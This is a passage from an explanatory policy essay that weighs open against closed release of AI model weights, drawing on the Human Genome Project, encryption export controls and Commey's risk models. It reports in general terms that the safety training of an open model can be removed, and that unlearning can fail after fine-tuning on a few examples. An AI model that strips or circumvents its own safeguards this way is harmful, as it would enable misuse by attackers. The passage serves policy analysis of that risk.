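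Being able to download a model also doesn't guarantee being able to use it, whereas anyone with an ordinary computer could search the public genome. Tan and colleagues compare large open models to a free library that has grown so big that readers have to hire a guide, so in practice people pay to use public books.

A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The public genome project had a budget of $200 million a year. Even with twice that, to allow for inflation, a public AI project could develop about one such model a year and would have nothing left to run it.

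Public efforts are well below that. The largest in Europe is OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 institutions with more than 10 million hours of processor time on public supercomputers. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, that time is worth about $20 million, a tenth or less of what a leading model costs. Tan and colleagues, who want more such projects, call the models it has produced so far "unremarkable" compared with the leading open ones.

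Public computing has done better where training costs less. LAION, a German nonprofit, used public supercomputers to train models that link pictures or sounds to text. Tan and colleagues report that these models matched or beat similar ones from closed laboratories when they came out. In January 2026, people downloaded LAION's sound model 14 million times, compared with 6 million for one of Meta's most popular small language models. This suggests that a public rival can set the standard more easily for specialised models, such as those for science, than for general ones.

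Some people object that government technology projects are slow, wasteful and open to capture by private interests. Tan and colleagues cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope in reply, but these are weak evidence because none had to keep pace with a better-funded commercial rival. The genome project did keep pace with a commercial rival, but its leaders could raise output tenfold within a year because their funders could afford the machines. Vincent and colleagues admit that an uncompetitive public model risks irrelevance, though they think even a weak one would teach governments something. A serious public competitor might also make the race less safe, because it would add a team, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams makes each of them less careful.

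A cheaper option is to pay to run models that others have already released. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, pools donated computing from several countries so that people can use Switzerland's Apertus for free. This widens access, but it doesn't narrow the gap with the leading models, and it depends on others continuing to release good models.

### Information and working capability

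A DNA sequence does nothing until a scientist uses it in a laboratory, but a model whose weights are on someone's computer can write working attack code or answer a beginner's series of questions about a virus. Publishing the genome mainly endangered the privacy of the people whose DNA was sequenced, while a misused model could harm anyone.

An open model has only the safeguards that training left in its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well those safeguards hold up. Some developers try to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but the best methods have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Users can also weaken a model's safety training unintentionally when they adapt the model to their own work. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data lasts much longer,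 since the model never learns it, but a user can still supply that material later and ask the model to use it.

This assessment comes from people with a stake in openness. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, wrote the framework together. They conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and that before release a developer should train a copy of its model to do harm, to learn what an attacker could make it do.

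Supporters of open weights argue that a release should be judged by the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other models, much as Anthropic argued over Fable 5. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports a related argument from the July 2026 industry letter, that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

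This side's best precedent comes from Vermeer's history of encryption. For about two decades, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software. Determined foreign users got it anyway, American firms lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that experts were still finding years later. Vermeer therefore warns against policies that depend on controlling software or model weights.

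The comparison with encryption is imperfect because a good programmer can rebuild an encryption method from a published description, while rebuilding a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Withholding weights can therefore delay others until someone else publishes an equally capable model, and the value of that delay depends on who is being delayed.

Commey's model makes this precise. Suppose a group finds a substitute for the withheld model at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is

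e^(−λt)

and this is also how much release adds to what the group can expect to have by then, as a share of the full capability. In Commey's main example λ is 0.95 for skilled attackers, who can steal a model or use a foreign one, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year, release has added e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39 for the attackers and e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50 for the defenders, so withholding the model held back the defenders more. But amateur attackers with no other source have a λ close to 0, and release gives them nearly the full capability.

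Open release therefore looks best when the main threat is a foreign intelligence service and worst when it is a large number of amateurs. Commey assumed the two rates, and nobody has measured how long either group takes to find a substitute. The four-month gap between open and closed models does not measure this, since a group may take much longer to put a new model to use.

### A cost–benefit case

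Biological weapons are the clearest example of a danger from amateurs. Let *G* be the yearly economic gain from having a model's weights open, over and above what a paid interface to the same model would give. Let *p* be the extra chance each year that release leads to a pandemic, *N* the number of people it would kill and *V* the money value placed on one life. Release is worth it, on these terms alone, if

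G > p × N × V

In 2025, an AI safety researcher estimated that open models able to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than closed models with good safeguards. The estimate is very uncertain, and most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. That implies a *p* of about 0.33% a year (100,000 divided by 30 million). At $1 million to $10 million a life, the expected damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

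Estimates of the gain are much less direct. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they cite a study of open-source software that puts its long-run contribution at about 2.2% of national income. For a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, that is $2.2 trillion a year. One model cannot be worth as much as all open-source software, and much of its value would exist anyway through the paid interface, so even a tenth of that figure, $220 billion a year, is a generous estimate of the gain from releasing it.

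Setting the two sides equal gives the highest *p* at which release still pays.

| Yearly gain from open weights | Life valued at $1 million | Life valued at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.33% | 0.03% |
| $220 billion | 0.73% | 0.07% |
| $2.2 trillion | 7.3% | 0.73% |

With the researcher's *p* of 0.33%, release comes out ahead in three of the six cases, behind in two and even in one. At 1%, it comes out behind in five. If an equally capable open model is already available, *p* for the next such model is close to zero, and release comes out ahead in all six.

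The result depends mostly on *p*, and *p* depends on whether the model is the first open one that can give this kind of help. So people who agree on the value of openness can still disagree about a particular model. Measures outside AI could also settle some of the argument. For example, if every company that makes DNA to order screened its customers and their orders properly, *p* would fall for all models.

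The calculation leaves out one effect that favors open release and one that counts against it. The same researcher thinks that open weights help outsiders do safety research, and puts the expected deaths from much more powerful AI at about a fifth of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. If that estimate is right, open weights would offset 100,000 deaths by reducing the danger by just one part in 16,000. On that basis the researcher judged the benefits larger than the harms, but still declined to campaign for such releases. Against open release, Tse and colleagues point out that each release in a series can look acceptable on its own while the total danger keeps growing.

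### Who enforces a company's mission

The public genome project's funders could cut off money to a laboratory that withheld its data. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, most of whom do not require them to serve a public mission.

The law helps only a little. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, only shareholders above a minimum stake, not members of the public, can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated purpose. Anthropic has also set up a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to appoint part of its board. Unlike the genome project's funders, the trust does not control funding.

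Commey describes a company's aim as profit minus a share χ of the harm its release causes. A company that pays for none of the damage and does not care about it has a χ of 0. A declared mission is in effect a promise to behave as if χ were 1, but outsiders cannot observe whether the company keeps that promise. Commey adds that a company earning fees from a closed model may restrict it more than is good for the public, while one that wants to undercut a rival may release too much. We therefore cannot tell whether a choice was wrong just from the fact that the company profits from it.

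Voluntary safety policies have a similar weakness. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Licences for open models are also hard to enforce. Chinese military researchers reportedly used Meta's models even though the licence forbade it.

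Openness has an advantage here because anyone can check whether a company has released a model's weights, and the company cannot reverse the release when its owners or finances change. A company that promises to run a closed model for everyone's benefit has to keep that promise year after year, and Celera did not keep its promise of quarterly releases. The advantage applies only to models already released, though, and a company can keep its next model closed, as Meta apparently plans to.

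The closest AI equivalent to the Bermuda funders would be a government that pays for training on the condition of openness. Tan and colleagues suggest that public funding should also require developers to let outsiders audit their models. Such conditions could work for projects like Apertus and OpenEuroLLM, but they would have little influence over OpenAI or Anthropic unless those companies came to depend on public money or public computing resources.

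### Arrangements between open and closed

Five arrangements try to combine some of the benefits of open and closed release.

| Arrangement | Example | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | GPT-2, nine months | Time for defenders to prepare | Attackers may find a substitute first |
| Buyout | Proposed for Celera's genes | Pays the developer and ends the restrictions | The price, and any danger in the model |
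| Managed access | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | The developer can withdraw it | Favours well-connected users |
| Tiered release after testing | GLM-5.3 | Stricter rules for riskier models | Voluntary, with no agreed limits |
| Public competitor | The Human Genome Project | No fees to protect | Cost |

A delay is useful only if defenders act during it. Commey assumes that chosen defenders put protection in place at an average rate μ, while skilled attackers find a substitute at the rate λ. The chance that the defenders finish first, within a window of τ years, is

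μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In the main example, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5). A one-year window then succeeds 70% of the time and an endless one 72%, so waiting longer than a year adds little. If attackers needed only four months on average to find a substitute (λ = 3), a four-month window would succeed 38% of the time and an endless one 45%. With slow defenders and fast attackers (μ = 0.5, λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. A developer that announces a head start for defenders should therefore say what defenders will have repaired by the end of it.

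Commey also compared four policies: permanent control, a head start for defenders followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost no safeguards. In the main example, the head start did slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and both did much better than permanent control. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
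|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Head start for defenders, then release | 31.3% |
| Permanent control | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The comparison is more useful for showing which factors change the result, such as the level of amateur misuse. Permanent control was best in only 2.5% of cases when that misuse was lowest and in 38.2% when it was highest. Safeguards that experts can remove were still worth having in most cases, because they deterred some amateurs.

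A buyout suits AI less well than it would have suited Celera, whose gene data were harmless. Paying a company to publish its newest model would be very expensive and would spread any dangerous abilities along with the useful ones. Buying an old model makes more sense once an open model has caught up with it, because by then it is worth little to its owner and adds little risk. Scientists could still learn from its weights how successive models differ. Celera and Myriad both released their data at that stage without being paid.

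Under managed access, the developer decides who counts as a legitimate user. Commey suggests approving critical organisations in advance, so that during an attack they can use a less restricted model, on the developer's computers or their own, and avoid refusals like those Hugging Face's staff met.

Tiered release ties the decision to test results. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on evidence of safety, not on a principle of openness or on commercial pressure. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can release a green model in full, but they release a yellow one in stages or to approved users and withhold a red one. If a model turns out to be red after release, the developer can only warn others and help them prepare.

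GLM-5.3 shows how this works in practice and where it falls short. Z.ai first let chosen security partners test the model, then opened an interface, and published the weights only when it judged its safety checks complete. Anthropic still issued its warning about the model. The two companies compete, and no outside body had the authority to decide between them. Tse and colleagues also set no numerical limits for the zones. They ask developers to weigh a model's abilities against the strength of society's defences, which is sensible but leaves developers a lot of room to rate their own models green.

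An independent tester with agreed limits would fix much of this for developers under its authority. But Özcan and colleagues observe that when one company thinks a model is too dangerous to publish, another can still release one like it with hardly any testing, so a single country's rules would mainly delay such releases.

A public competitor would have to pass the same tests. Vincent and colleagues accept that openness may conflict with safety for some models, and suggest that a public developer could publish less and give public auditors more access. Human Genome Project scientists never faced this conflict, because no part of the sequence was too dangerous to publish.
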